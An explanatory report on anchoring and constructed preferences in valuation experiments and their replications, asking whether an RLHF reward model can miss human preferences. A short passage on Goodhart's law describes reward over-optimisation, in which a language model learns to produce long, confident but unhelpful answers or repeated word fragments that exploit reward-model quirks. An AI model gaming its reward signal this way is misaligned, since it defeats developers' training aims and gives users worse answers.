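# Coherent arbitrariness: which features of preference stay stable across elicitations, and whether a reward model can miss them

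## What anchors, valuations and reward models are

Coherent arbitrariness is a pattern in how people value things. An irrelevant number that a person has just seen raises or lowers the amount she names, but her answers remain consistent with one another. She still values the better product above the worse one and wants more money for a longer nuisance. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) named the pattern and presented it as a challenge to a central premise of welfare economics, that someone who chooses A over B will be better off with A. Training AI systems on human judgements relies on a looser form of that premise.

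Their first experiment took place in the opening class of a market research course for MBA students. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and read them as a price in dollars, so 25 became $25. The experimenters showed the students a bottle of wine and described it briefly, without giving the shop price. Each student said whether they would buy the wine at the price from their digits, then named the highest price they would pay. The digits had nothing to do with the wine, but students with high digits named much higher prices than students with low ones.

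An elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference, whether by naming a price, rating, ranking or choosing. The $25 is an anchor, a number that comes before a valuation and should not affect it, but may. The student's willingness to pay (WTP) is the highest price she would pay. Its counterpart, willingness to accept (WTA), is the least a person would take to give something up or put up with it. Four of the six experiments from 2003 measured WTA, for listening to an unpleasant noise over headphones.

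Psychologists studied anchors in estimates before they studied them in prices. Ariely and colleagues recount a 1974 demonstration in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. They asked people whether the number of African nations in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for the actual figure. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates, although everyone could see that the numbers were random. Such an estimate can be wrong because the United Nations has a list of members, but it is much less clear whether a price for a bottle of wine can be wrong in the same way.

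### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

A buyer who expects to pay whatever she names has a reason to name less than the item is worth to her. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes this reason. The person states her WTP, and a price is then drawn at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys at the drawn price, and if it is higher, she buys nothing. Her figure therefore determines whether she buys, but not the price.

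Suppose the wine is worth $20 to the student and the price can fall anywhere between $0 and $40. If she states $14 and the price comes out at $17, there is no sale, and she misses a bargain worth $3 to her. If she states $26 and the price comes out at $23, she has to buy, and pays $3 more than the bottle is worth to her. When the price doesn't fall between her stated figure and $20, the result is the same as if she had stated $20. A false figure can therefore leave her worse off but never better off, which is what economists mean when they call honesty a weakly dominant strategy. If her true value is *v*, her stated figure is *W* and the price is *P*, her gain is *v* − *P* when *P* ≤ *W* and zero otherwise. By setting *W* = *v*, she makes every purchase with a positive gain and avoids every purchase with a negative one.

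The penalty for a mistake is small, though. If all prices from $0 to $40 are equally likely, stating $20 earns her $5.00 on average and stating $14 or $26 earns her $4.55, so an error of $6 costs her 45 cents. The procedure removes the motive to deliberately misstate a value, but it gives people little reason to search hard for the exact one.

For WTA the rule is reversed. In the first noise experiment, each participant named the lowest payment she would accept to hear the noise, and a computer drew a price between 5 and 100 cents. If the computer's price was higher than hers, she heard the noise and received the computer's price. Someone who would accept 40 cents but asks for 60 will miss an offer of 55.

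People can learn to follow these rules. Schubert (2023), in *Using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism to Teach Willingness to Pay and Consumer Surplus*, offered a $10 bill to 238 economics students after explaining the best strategy and quizzing them on the rules. The share who stated $10 was 64% in a practice round and 93% in the round that counted. In rural Uganda, Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field*, found that about 86% of participants stated the right figure for a voucher they could exchange for 1,400 shillings on the spot. But they also cite an experiment by Cason and Plott in which many participants stated less than $2 for a token worth $2. Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026), in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, report that average WTA rose when the experimenters raised the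 top of the price range, although the object's value stayed fixed.

All these tests used objects that, unlike a bottle of wine, have a known cash value, so an experimenter could mark an answer as wrong. Burchardi and colleagues remark that when a participant states a figure, the method relies on her being able to "retrieve or construct" her own value. She can retrieve the value of a banknote but may have to construct one for the wine, and an incentive to report a value honestly is of limited help if she does not yet have one.

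### Constructed preferences

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, instead of retrieving it from memory. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, contrast this idea with the usual assumption in economics that preferences already exist and that choices reveal them. They describe an expectant father shopping for his first baby stroller. He notices that strollers differ in weight, but a heavy one might be more stable and a light one easier to steer, so he does not know which to prefer, let alone how much weight should matter. A mother who has owned a heavy stroller knows that she wants a light one and that weight matters most to her.

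Hoeffler and Ariely think both schools are right some of the time, because people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of product, and those preferences settle with experience. In their studies, preferences settled fastest among participants who had faced real trade-offs, and choosing also made preferences more stable. If they are right, the person and the subject determine how much of a preference exists before anyone asks about it. The student may have no price in mind for the wine, only a range of prices that would seem acceptable, and still be quite sure that she likes wine better than vinegar.

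### Four features of a preference

"Her preference for the wine" can mean several things, and an anchor may affect them differently. Suppose the student answers the same questions in two separate lives, once with digits ending in 10 and once with digits ending in 60. The numbers below are invented.

| Feature | Question | After 10 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Highest price for one ordinary bottle | $10 | $30 |
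| Order | Ordinary bottle or rare bottle? | Rare | Rare |
| Sensitivity | Highest price for three ordinary bottles | $24 | $72 |
| Exchange rate | Boxes of chocolates she would give up for one ordinary bottle | 2 | 2 |

A level is the absolute value a person gives to one option. Order is which of two options she values more. Sensitivity is how much her valuation changes when one attribute changes, such as the number of bottles or the length of a noise. An exchange rate is how much of one good or attribute she gives up for a unit of another. In this example, the level triples and the order does not change.

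Her sensitivity to quantity can be measured in dollars or as a ratio. Two extra bottles add $14 to her price in the first life and $42 in the second, so her sensitivity in dollars triples along with the level. The ratio stays the same, since three bottles are worth 2.4 times as much as one in both lives. Anyone who claims that people respond to quantity in a stable way has to specify which measure they mean.

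A price is an exchange rate between a good and money, and two prices imply an exchange rate between wine and chocolates. If she values a box of chocolates at $10 in both lives, her prices imply that a bottle is worth one box in the first life and three in the second. But when asked directly how many boxes a bottle is worth, she says two in both lives. An anchor could distort her prices without changing the rate at which she would trade wine for chocolates, or it could distort both. Only an experiment in which people are asked about the trade without any mention of money can distinguish these cases.

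Order also depends on exchange rates more often than the wine example suggests. Choosing the rare bottle over the ordinary one is easy because it is better in the one respect that counts. Choosing between a bottle of wine and three boxes of chocolates is harder. If she values a bottle at two boxes, she takes the chocolates. If something irrelevant raises that value to four boxes, she takes the wine. An influence that shifts exchange rates will therefore reverse some orders but not the easy ones, and a study that tests only easy comparisons will overstate how stable order is.

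### Reward models and Goodhart's law

Developers train a reward model on human judgements to score outputs, then use its scores to guide the training of another model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model, a program that produces text, to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

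Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert, for example, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, the question of which poem is better has no factual answer, so developers ask people to choose. From many such choices, the reward model learns to take in a question and an answer and return a single number. The training formula pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one.

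Most of this elicitation records how people order answers. Developers can also have people rate one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5, which gives a level for each answer, but Lambert reports that they commonly train on relative judgements. Some give their labellers (the people who make the judgements) a scale of five or eight steps, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but even then they often reduce the reply to a plain choice before training. He adds that the chosen answer need not be correct. Both answers may be bad, and the labeller has only indicated which is better.

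A reward model's score is a stand-in for what people want, so Goodhart's law applies to it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when people start to aim at it. A school that drills its pupils for one test will raise their marks without teaching them much more. Lambert describes the same pattern in language models as over-optimisation. The reward model's scores keep rising through training, while the quality of the answers improves for a time and then declines. The language model may come to produce long, confident answers that help nobody, or to repeat rare fragments of words that score well because of a quirk in the reward model.

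### The puzzle

Applying Goodhart's law requires a measure and the thing it stood for, which this report calls the target. For a reward model, the target is whatever its scores ought to match. A miss is a disagreement between the reward model and the target that counts as an error. In the school example, the target is clearly whether pupils can do the sums. For a reward model, the natural candidate is what people want, but constructed preferences make it doubtful that there is a settled fact about what people want.

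Suppose a labeller rates an answer 8 out of 10 after seeing a high number and 4 after seeing a low one, and the reward model's score corresponds to a 6. We have no independent record to show whether the model missed the labeller's preference, as the UN membership list did for estimates about African nations. Ariely and colleagues raise the same difficulty for prices, asking how a price influenced by a person's social security number could reveal a true preference in any meaningful sense. Lambert acknowledges that the whole method assumes human preferences exist in some form, and notes that some behavioural economists have denied this.

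It seems that a reward model can be wrong about what people want, and not just differ from the answers they happened to give. For example, a model that gives its top score to a string of repeated word fragments seems to have missed the order of people's preferences, because any labeller would rank a clear answer above that string, whatever number she had seen first.

Whether a reward model can miss a labeller's preferences depends largely on which of the four features stay stable when the elicitation changes. If her orders or exchange rates come out the same after any anchor and in any format, the reward model can get them wrong, even if she makes up her levels on the spot. If all four features shift with the manner of asking, it is hard to see what the model could miss. Stability may not be enough either. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembers her earlier choices and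 sticks to them will look perfectly consistent, whether or not she had any preference before the first one.

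## The laboratory experiments of 2003

The student who priced the wine was one of 55 in her class. They all answered the same two questions about six products, which cost about $70 on average in the shops. The products were the wine, a better bottle of wine, a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, a book on graphic design and a box of Belgian chocolates. A random device picked which of the two answers would count. If it picked the yes or no, that answer decided whether the student bought the product at the price from her digits. If it picked her highest price, the experimenters ran the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Ariely and colleagues report that the students understood that either answer could lead to a purchase, and that nobody could buy more than one product.

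Ariely described the session differently in a popular account, HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*. In that version, the highest bidder for each product came to the front of the class, paid for it and took it away. If the winners paid what they had bid, students had a reason to bid low, so their bids may not have been the most they were willing to pay. This matters little when comparing students with high and low digits, because they all followed the same rules.

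Ariely and colleagues sorted the students by their digits into five equal groups and averaged the prices in each group. These are the averages for the groups with the lowest and the highest digits:

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.46 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.23 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.20 |
| Trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.03 |
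| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.34 |
| Chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.16 |

(The HuffPost account gives the top group's bids as 216 to 346 percent higher, but those figures are the multiples in the last column. Paying 2.16 times as much means paying 116 percent more.)

The experimenters had reminded the students that the digits were random. When Ariely asked them afterwards whether the digits had influenced their bids, they dismissed the idea.

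Comparing the two extreme groups makes the effect look as large as possible. When Ariely and colleagues split the class in half instead, students with higher digits named prices 57 to 107 percent above those of the other half. The correlation between digits and price ranged from 0.32 for the book to 0.52 for the keyboard. Squaring these correlations shows that the digits accounted for 10 to 27 percent of the variation in prices. Most of the variation had other sources, and some of it may well have come from real differences in how much students wanted each item.

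### Order, ratios and differences in the classroom prices

More than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one, so the order within each pair hardly depended on their digits. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) later summarized the wine result as holding for all of the students.

Before the students wrote anything down, however, Drazen Prelec told them that the average bottle, a 1998 Côtes du Rhône, had received 86 points from one wine magazine, and that the rare bottle, a 1996 Hermitage, had received 92 from another and was the finest of its name since 1990. The 2005 summary acknowledges that this information made it obvious which wine was better. A student who had never tasted wine could have ranked them correctly from the description. The stable order therefore shows that an anchor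 does not stop people from using plain information about quality, but it is weaker evidence of their taste in wine.

The order of the students' preferences is the weakest feature that could have stayed stable. We can also use the average prices to calculate how much more the students would pay for the rare bottle, as a ratio or a difference in dollars.

| Digits | Average wine | Rare wine | Rare ÷ average | Rare − average |
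|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $11.73 | 1.36 | $3.09 |
| Second fifth | $14.45 | $22.45 | 1.55 | $8.00 |
| Middle fifth | $12.55 | $18.09 | 1.44 | $5.54 |
| Fourth fifth | $15.45 | $24.55 | 1.59 | $9.10 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 | 1.35 | $9.64 |

The ratio was almost identical in the lowest and highest groups and somewhat higher in the three between, with no steady trend as the digits rose. But the difference in dollars was three times as large in the highest group as in the lowest. The students therefore valued the rare wine's extra quality fairly consistently as a percentage, but not in dollars. The pattern was similar but rougher for the keyboard and trackball. The keyboard was worth between 1.6 and 2.3 times as much as the trackball in all five groups, with no steady trend, while the difference between them grew from $7.45 in the lowest group to $29.46 in the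 highest.

The digits raised some prices by a larger factor than others, which changed the ratios between prices and the order of some unrelated products. From the lowest group to the highest, the average price of the keyboard rose by a factor of 3.46 and that of the chocolates by only 2.16, so a keyboard went from being worth 1.7 boxes of chocolates to 2.7. The chocolates were worth more than the trackball in the lowest group ($9.55 against $8.64) but less in the highest ($20.64 against $26.18). The design book likewise came out above the rare wine in the lowest group and below it in the highest.

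These reversals come from small groups. Each group must have had 11 students, and all thirty averages that Ariely and colleagues report are consistent with 11 whole-dollar answers. The chocolates' lead of 91 cents in the lowest group therefore amounts to $10 in total, and a single student who named $11 more for the trackball would have erased it. The groups also consisted of different people, so one may have contained more chocolate lovers. Ariely and colleagues claimed a stable order only within the wines and within the computer accessories. The classroom prices don't show whether an anchor can reverse one person's order of chocolates and trackballs.

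### Prices for an unpleasant noise

A student with only a rough idea of a keyboard's shop price could still be clear about how much she wants one. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise, which has no shop price. Participants heard a sample before they priced it, so they knew exactly what they would be paid to endure. Earlier work had also found that people's sensitivity to such noises hardly changes with repetition, so the experimenters could play the same noise many times.

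They also used the noise to test how far the influence of past choices extends. An adult has made thousands of purchases. If each had helped settle what comfort is worth to her in general, she would arrive at the laboratory with a firm price for half a minute of discomfort that an anchor could not move much.

In the first noise experiment, 132 people recruited at MIT took part, about half of them undergraduates and most of the rest MBA students. Everyone listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream, similar to a broadcast warning signal. Some were asked whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents, others were asked the same about 50 cents, and the rest weren't asked. Then all of them named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, going through the three durations three times. After each answer, the computer checked whether the person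 would refuse 5 cents less and accept 5 cents more. If not, it prompted them to reconsider their price.

People who had considered 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, and people who had considered 10 cents asked for 39.8 cents. The group without an anchor asked for 43.9 cents, which was not significantly different from the 10-cent group, so the high anchor seems to have had nearly all the effect. However, the experimenters showed all three groups the same chart of the prices that the computer might draw, with low prices more likely than high ones. This chart may have acted as an anchor on everyone, since Palma and colleagues found that people ask for more when the range of possible prices goes higher.

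The higher anchor reduced people's earnings. The 50-cent group's asking prices exceeded the offers more often, so they heard 2.8 of the nine sounds on average and earned $1.53, while the 10-cent group heard 4.5 and earned $2.16. Prices fell a little between the first round and the second, but the gap between the groups did not close significantly over the nine trials.

Within each group, people asked for more money when the noise was longer. The averages across all groups were 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds, so people wanted 2.3 times as much for six times the noise. Ariely and colleagues also calculated the ratios between each participant's prices for different durations, and these did not differ significantly between the anchor groups. These ratios are better evidence than those of the wine prices, which come from group averages, because they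 compare each person's answers with her own. The differences in cents were less stable and depended slightly on the anchor, as one would expect if an anchor multiplies all of a person's prices by about the same factor.

Stakes of a few cents give people little reason to think hard, so in the next experiment Ariely and colleagues raised them tenfold. Ninety MIT students priced 100, 300 and 600 seconds of noise, and the computer drew prices of up to $10. The anchor came from three digits of each student's own social security number, so 678 became $6.78. Students could not reasonably take this number as a hint from the experimenters about the noise's value or a hidden risk to their hearing. Those with digits above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and those below it for $3.55. Despite the higher stakes, this gap was proportionally a little larger than the one between the 50-cent and 10-cent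 groups.

(The 2003 paper calls these the first three digits of the number and the 2005 summary calls them the last three. At the time, the first three digits depended on where a person had applied for the number, so only the last three were close to random. The students' digits ran from 041 to 997 with a median of 505, which is about what one would expect from the last three.)

### Auctions

In ordinary markets people can see what others pay. Ariely and colleagues expected that people who traded together would come to agree on a price, but that the anchor would still affect it. In their experiment, 53 MIT students first considered hearing the noise again for either 10 cents or $1. They then bid against each other in groups of six to eight for the chance to earn money by listening to it. The three lowest bidders heard the noise, and each received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. As in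 the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, bidders therefore had no reason to misstate their prices.

With the 10-cent anchor, the average bids were 24 cents for a 10-second sound, 38 cents for 30 seconds and 67 cents for 60 seconds. With the $1 anchor, they were 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11. Over nine rounds, neither the bids nor the auction prices in the two conditions showed any sign of converging. The payment per sound averaged 8 cents after the 10-cent anchor and 59 cents after the $1 anchor.

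In seven of the eight groups, the spread of the bids shrank over the rounds. The bidders in each group had all started from the same anchor, and every bid went up on a board where the others could read it. Their agreement shows that they learned from one another's bids, which the anchor had partly shaped. An observer who watched only one group might have mistaken the common price for what the noise was really worth.

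These auctions are also the clearest case in which the ratios did not hold. After the low anchor, bids for 60 seconds of noise were 2.8 times those for 10 seconds, and after the high anchor they were 4.5 times as high. The difference between the bids for the two durations grew from 43 cents to $1.64. Only the order of the bids stayed the same, with longer noises still drawing higher bids.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The ratios come from the averages of whole conditions, not from each bidder's own answers, so a few very high bids could distort them. The anchors differed by a factor of ten instead of five. Bidders could also see one another's bids, so one eccentric bidder could affect a whole group. The 53 students formed only eight markets, which makes the results less certain than they would be with 53 independent bidders. Still, the auctions are closer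 than the individual pricing sessions to how people settle on prices outside a laboratory, and they show that we can't assume that ratios are stable.

### The same durations in a different sequence

So far sensitivity has meant how much more a person asks for a longer noise when she prices several durations in a row. The experiment with higher stakes also shows what happens before she has anything to compare. One group of students priced the durations from shortest to longest, and another from longest to shortest. The averages were:

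| Duration | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 (first answer) | $2.01 (last answer) |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 (last answer) | $5.16 (first answer) |

In their first answers, one group asked for $3.78 to hear 100 seconds of noise and the other asked for $5.16 to hear 600 seconds, about 1.4 times as much for a noise six times as long. The difference is statistically significant, so people had some sense of how bad ten minutes of noise would be before pricing any other duration. But that sense was faint, as Ariely and colleagues had predicted. They reasoned that if people have little idea how much to ask for, the first answer should stay near the anchor whatever the duration, and only later answers should move away from it.

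The students became much more sensitive to duration once they had priced more than one. Those who started with the shortest noise ended up asking 1.9 times as much for the longest as for the shortest, while those who started with the longest ended up asking 2.6 times as much. The sixfold change in duration therefore had at least three different effects on price, depending on whether the prices came from the same person or from different people and, for the same person, on which duration came first.

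Here the differences in dollars were steadier than the ratios, the opposite of the result for the wines. The students who started low raised their price by $3.37 in total, and those who started high lowered theirs by $3.15. It seems that people first settled on a price and then adjusted it by about the same amount, up or down. A change of about $3 makes a larger ratio when the price falls to $2 than when it rises from $3.78. The experiments offer no single rule for what stays constant when price levels change, since the anchor groups in the first noise experiment had similar ratios but the two sequences here produced similar differences.

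Comparing prices from different people can hide even the order of the durations. Students who had already priced 600 seconds of noise asked for $3.65 to hear 300 seconds, while students who had not priced anything asked for $3.78 to hear 100 seconds. The 13-cent gap is too small to mean much, but anyone who saw only these two figures would conclude that people don't mind three times as much noise. The students in each group knew that a longer noise was worse, as their answers showed when they priced more than one duration.

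### Three anchors in turn

The sequence of durations mattered because the first price affected the later ones. Ariely and colleagues then asked whether a new anchor could undo the effect of the first. They played 44 MIT students three sounds that were about equally annoying but easy to tell apart: a steady high-pitched tone, a fluctuating one and white noise. Before pricing each sound, the students considered a hypothetical payment for hearing it again. The payments were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for some students, and the reverse order for others.

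The students who began with 10 cents asked for 33.5 cents on average for the first sound, 43.5 for the second and 45.3 for the third. The students who began with 90 cents asked for 72.8, 63.2 and 63.1. The third sound gives the best comparison because by then both groups had seen the same three anchors. If people treated the anchors as information and weighed them equally, the two groups should have asked for about the same amount. If the most recent anchor mattered most, the students who had just seen 90 cents should have asked for more than those who had just seen 10. They asked for about 18 cents less, so the first anchor must have had the strongest effect.

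The first anchor's effect did weaken, however. The gap between the groups fell from 39 cents for the first sound to 20 cents for the second, when both groups considered 50 cents. The last anchors were as far apart as the first ones but barely changed the average prices. The first anchor did not fix prices permanently, but each later anchor affected them less than the first had.

The students' yes and no answers support the same conclusion. On the first sound, 55 percent said they would listen again for 10 cents and 73 percent for 90 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the third sound, the figures were 41 and 82 percent, a highly significant difference. Ariely and colleagues conclude that the students had no firm price at first but had acquired one by the end. The first claim is less well supported, because the percentages fit groups of 22 (55 and 73 percent would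 be 12 and 16 students), and a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

### A range of acceptable prices

To explain these results, Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. They imagine a student who would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. She would buy the average wine at $3 and refuse it at $40. A price of $25 is inside her range, so the range doesn't determine whether she buys, and something irrelevant may affect her decision.

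If she says yes, the average wine is worth at least $25 to her, so its price must fall between $25 and $30. Its possible range has shrunk from $25 to $5. The rare wine is better, so it must be worth more than $25 too, when before it could have been worth as little as $10. If she says no, the average wine is worth less than $25, but the rare wine could still be worth anything from $10 to $50, as long as she prices it above the average one.

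Ariely and colleagues call this process imprinting. A person's valuations are malleable until she makes a first choice, and then she fits later answers to it. Their 2005 summary adds that people will be most consistent when they remember the first choice and can easily see what it implies for the next one. Choices that are close together and involve numbers help. The noise experiments meet all these conditions, since participants priced 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the same noise within minutes. A person who prices a keyboard in March and a holiday in June has much less to guide her second answer.

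The account explains why people rank obviously better options higher, but it leaves some results unexplained. The students with the highest digits had considered prices of $80 to $99 for the average wine, but the prices they named for it averaged $27.91, so at most three of the eleven can have valued it at $80 or more. The others should have refused the price from their digits, and refusing $80 is consistent with any value from $5 to $30. Yet this group named prices averaging more than three times those of the students with the lowest digits. The number must have influenced them by some means other than a choice that set a precedent. Ariely and colleagues accept this gap, saying that psychologists have several explanations of anchoring and that their own argument doesn't depend on which is right.

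The classroom experiment is also poor evidence that a first choice shapes later ones, because the students reconsidered the price formed from their digits before valuing each product. Their answers may have been consistent across products only because the same number shifted every price in the same direction. The experiment with three anchors is more convincing because the anchor changed from one sound to the next.

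The account also doesn't explain why ratios hold when they do. After the student agrees to pay $25 for the average wine, paying $50 for the rare one would be as consistent as paying $31. Research on the senses suggests an explanation, which Ariely and colleagues discuss in a footnote. When psychologists ask people to assign numbers to the loudness of tones, one person may call a tone 5 and another may call it 100, yet both may give a second tone twice their first number. Daniel Kahneman and others proposed that people name prices in a similar way, so the amounts are arbitrary and only the ratios are meaningful.

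Ariely and colleagues object that a dollar is not like a point on a scale invented for an experiment. People spend dollars every day and should know what one is worth in small pleasures. If the students had rated the noise in points, arbitrary levels would have been no surprise. In the last of the six experiments, people traded the noise against an unpleasant drink instead of money, and an anchor moved those trades too, which supports the objection. But the objection explains why arbitrary prices are surprising and does not show that Kahneman is wrong about how people produce them.

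It is also unclear how widely a first choice affects later ones. An anchor for one sound affected the prices people gave two other sounds. But years of shopping had not given them a stable price for discomfort, and the anchors had no detectable effect on how they compared the noise with other annoyances or with a painful squeeze of the finger. Ariely and colleagues suspect that people keep their answers consistent only within a narrow range of similar questions.

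### Retractions of Ariely's other work

Journals have retracted two other papers by Ariely, the first author of the 2003 paper. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* lists them as a 2012 paper on dishonesty, retracted over concerns that someone had fabricated data, and a 2002 paper on procrastination. The 2002 paper dates from about the same time as the anchoring experiments. After other researchers failed to replicate one of its studies, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) examined its data and published what they consider evidence of fraud in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*. Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026) reports that the anomalies include duplicated observations, and that Ariely said his records and memory are insufficient to explain the anomalies.

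These findings concern other data and are not evidence against the anchoring experiments. But Ariely says he entered and analysed the classroom prices himself. The averages fit whole-dollar answers from 11 people, which can rule out some arithmetic errors but not invented numbers. The retractions are a good reason to give more weight to results from other laboratories, which have not always matched the originals. For instance, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects when they repeated the procedure with common market goods (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*).

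## Replications and meta-analyses of anchored valuations

Retraction Watch lists retractions of two other papers by Ariely and two expressions of concern (formal warnings from a journal). These warnings are about a 2004 paper on payment and a 2008 paper on dishonesty. Ariely's *An Update* (2026) discusses the procrastination data. The critics who exposed those data publish their evidence of fraud under *Fake data* on Data Colada, where none of the ten latest titles and summaries mentions the anchoring paper.

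The lack of an accusation doesn't show that the 2003 data are sound. Drazen Prelec shared the classroom data with Fudenberg and colleagues, but they weren't looking for invented numbers.

### Repeating the classroom experiment

In 2010, Bergman, Ellingsen, Johannesson and Svensson repeated the classroom experiment with 116 undergraduates in Sweden. Both experiments included two bottles of wine, a design book and Belgian chocolates. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, report that the students' numbers significantly affected the prices of five of the six products.

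Fudenberg and colleagues found no such effect on WTP at UCLA. Each of their 78 students pressed a key to make a computer draw a number from 0 to 99, then priced six products. For the four that resembled products in the 2003 study, students with the highest numbers offered 0.77 to 0.92 times as much as students with the lowest, a slight difference in the opposite direction from anchoring. The ratios for the other two products were 1.48 for a class organizer and 0.65 for a financial calculator. None of the differences was statistically significant.

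Fudenberg and colleagues also ran two experiments on willingness to accept (WTA) for similar products, one with an explanation of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure and one without. In both, the students with the highest anchor numbers asked for more than those with the lowest for every product, though usually not much more. The team concludes that anchoring is real but small, because they think the ratios of the high group's prices to the low group's would be unlikely to all exceed one by chance. But the ratios are not independent, because the same students priced all six products. In the first of these experiments, only 13 students had the lowest numbers, and if those students tended to ask for little anyway, all six ratios would exceed one without any anchoring.

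In the fourth experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, 108 students named the least they would accept for each of six lottery tickets. The anchors had no detectable effect, and their largest correlation with any price was 0.08. For a ticket with a 50 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, the students asked for $47.35 on average, close to its average payout of $50. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that anchoring disappears when people are familiar with what they are pricing, but the average payouts of these lotteries were also easy to calculate. They cite an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson that found a correlation of 0.45 for a more awkward, hypothetical lottery, which paid $287 with a chance of 17 percent and $18.50 otherwise.

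Yoon and colleagues tried to find out why the UCLA results were so different. Fudenberg and colleagues had made two obvious changes, using computer-drawn numbers instead of social security digits and a laboratory instead of a classroom, so Yoon and colleagues varied both. Some of their 116 undergraduates took part during a marketing research class, and others signed up for a laboratory session. Within each setting, some used the last two digits of their social security number and others drew a card from a deck numbered 0 to 99. The products included a mouse instead of a trackball, and coupons for a normal and a fancy dinner instead of the wines. Sales were real, and the buyers received $80 to spend.

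For each extra dollar in a student's number, the average price she named rose by 19 cents. Neither the setting nor the source of the number made a significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a large difference between sources. The effect of social security digits could have been anywhere from 18 cents per dollar weaker than that of the cards to 11 cents stronger (95 percent confidence interval).

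The table shows the ratio of offers from the fifth of students with the highest numbers to offers from the fifth with the lowest. In 2003, these ratios had ranged from 2.2 to 3.5.

| Product | Bergman and colleagues | Fudenberg and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design or art book | 2.68 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Chocolates | 2.11 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Keyboard | not included | 0.92 | 1.32 |
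| Mouse | not included | 0.77 | 1.50 |

Yoon and colleagues ran two more experiments. In one, they told 44 students that they were doing a class exercise on measuring demand and 38 others that they were in an experiment, because the second group might be more suspicious of the number. The effect was about 23 cents per dollar and did not differ significantly between the groups. In the other, each of 216 students drew a new card for every product, so that they didn't see the same number throughout. About half of them also wrote down what they had previously paid for similar things. The effect was 26 cents per dollar, and recalling past prices did not detectably weaken it. This counts against the idea that people use an anchor only when they can't think of a price.

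When Yoon and colleagues pooled their first two experiments with the data from 2003, Sweden and UCLA, the anchoring effect at UCLA was significantly smaller than in every other study. Differences in procedure did not explain this, but product prices may explain a little of it. An anchor seems to work best when it falls within the range that people might pay. In Yoon and colleagues' first experiment, 91 percent of the offers for chocolates were at or below about $25, so most of the possible anchors were far too high to be plausible prices. For the keyboard, $25 and $75 were both within the range of ordinary offers. Across the pooled studies, anchors had stronger effects on products like the keyboard than on products like the chocolates. The UCLA students offered an average of only $4.73 for chocolates and $3.92 for the class organizer, so few numbers between 0 and 99 would have seemed reasonable.

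### The dispute over the noise experiment

In a 2014 paper, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the first noise experiment. People who had considered 50 cents asked for 28.57 percent more than people who had considered 10 cents, a little over half the difference found in 2003. The p-value was 0.253, so if the anchor had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Maniadis and his coauthors interpreted this as a failure to replicate the result.

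Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who later exposed the procrastination data, disagreed in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013). They pointed out that the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a percentage effect larger than the original. The non-significant result therefore leaves the matter open.

They also explained why the estimate was imprecise. Nearly half of the prices in the replication were 10 cents or less. If an anchor doubled someone's price from 3 cents to 6, she might round both to 5, and the effect would not appear in the data. So they compared the anchor's effect with the effect of the noise's duration. Both effects were smaller in cents than in 2003, but the ratio between them was about the same.

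Their case is less convincing when the effect is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. The gap between the two anchor groups was 0.94 standard deviations in 2003 and 0.26 in the replication, where the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.64. The replication is therefore consistent with a moderate effect but not with one as large as the original estimate. Uri and colleagues acknowledge that the two results look more different on this scale. It seems that Maniadis and his coauthors gave a reason to expect a smaller effect than the one from 2003 but did not show that anchoring is absent.

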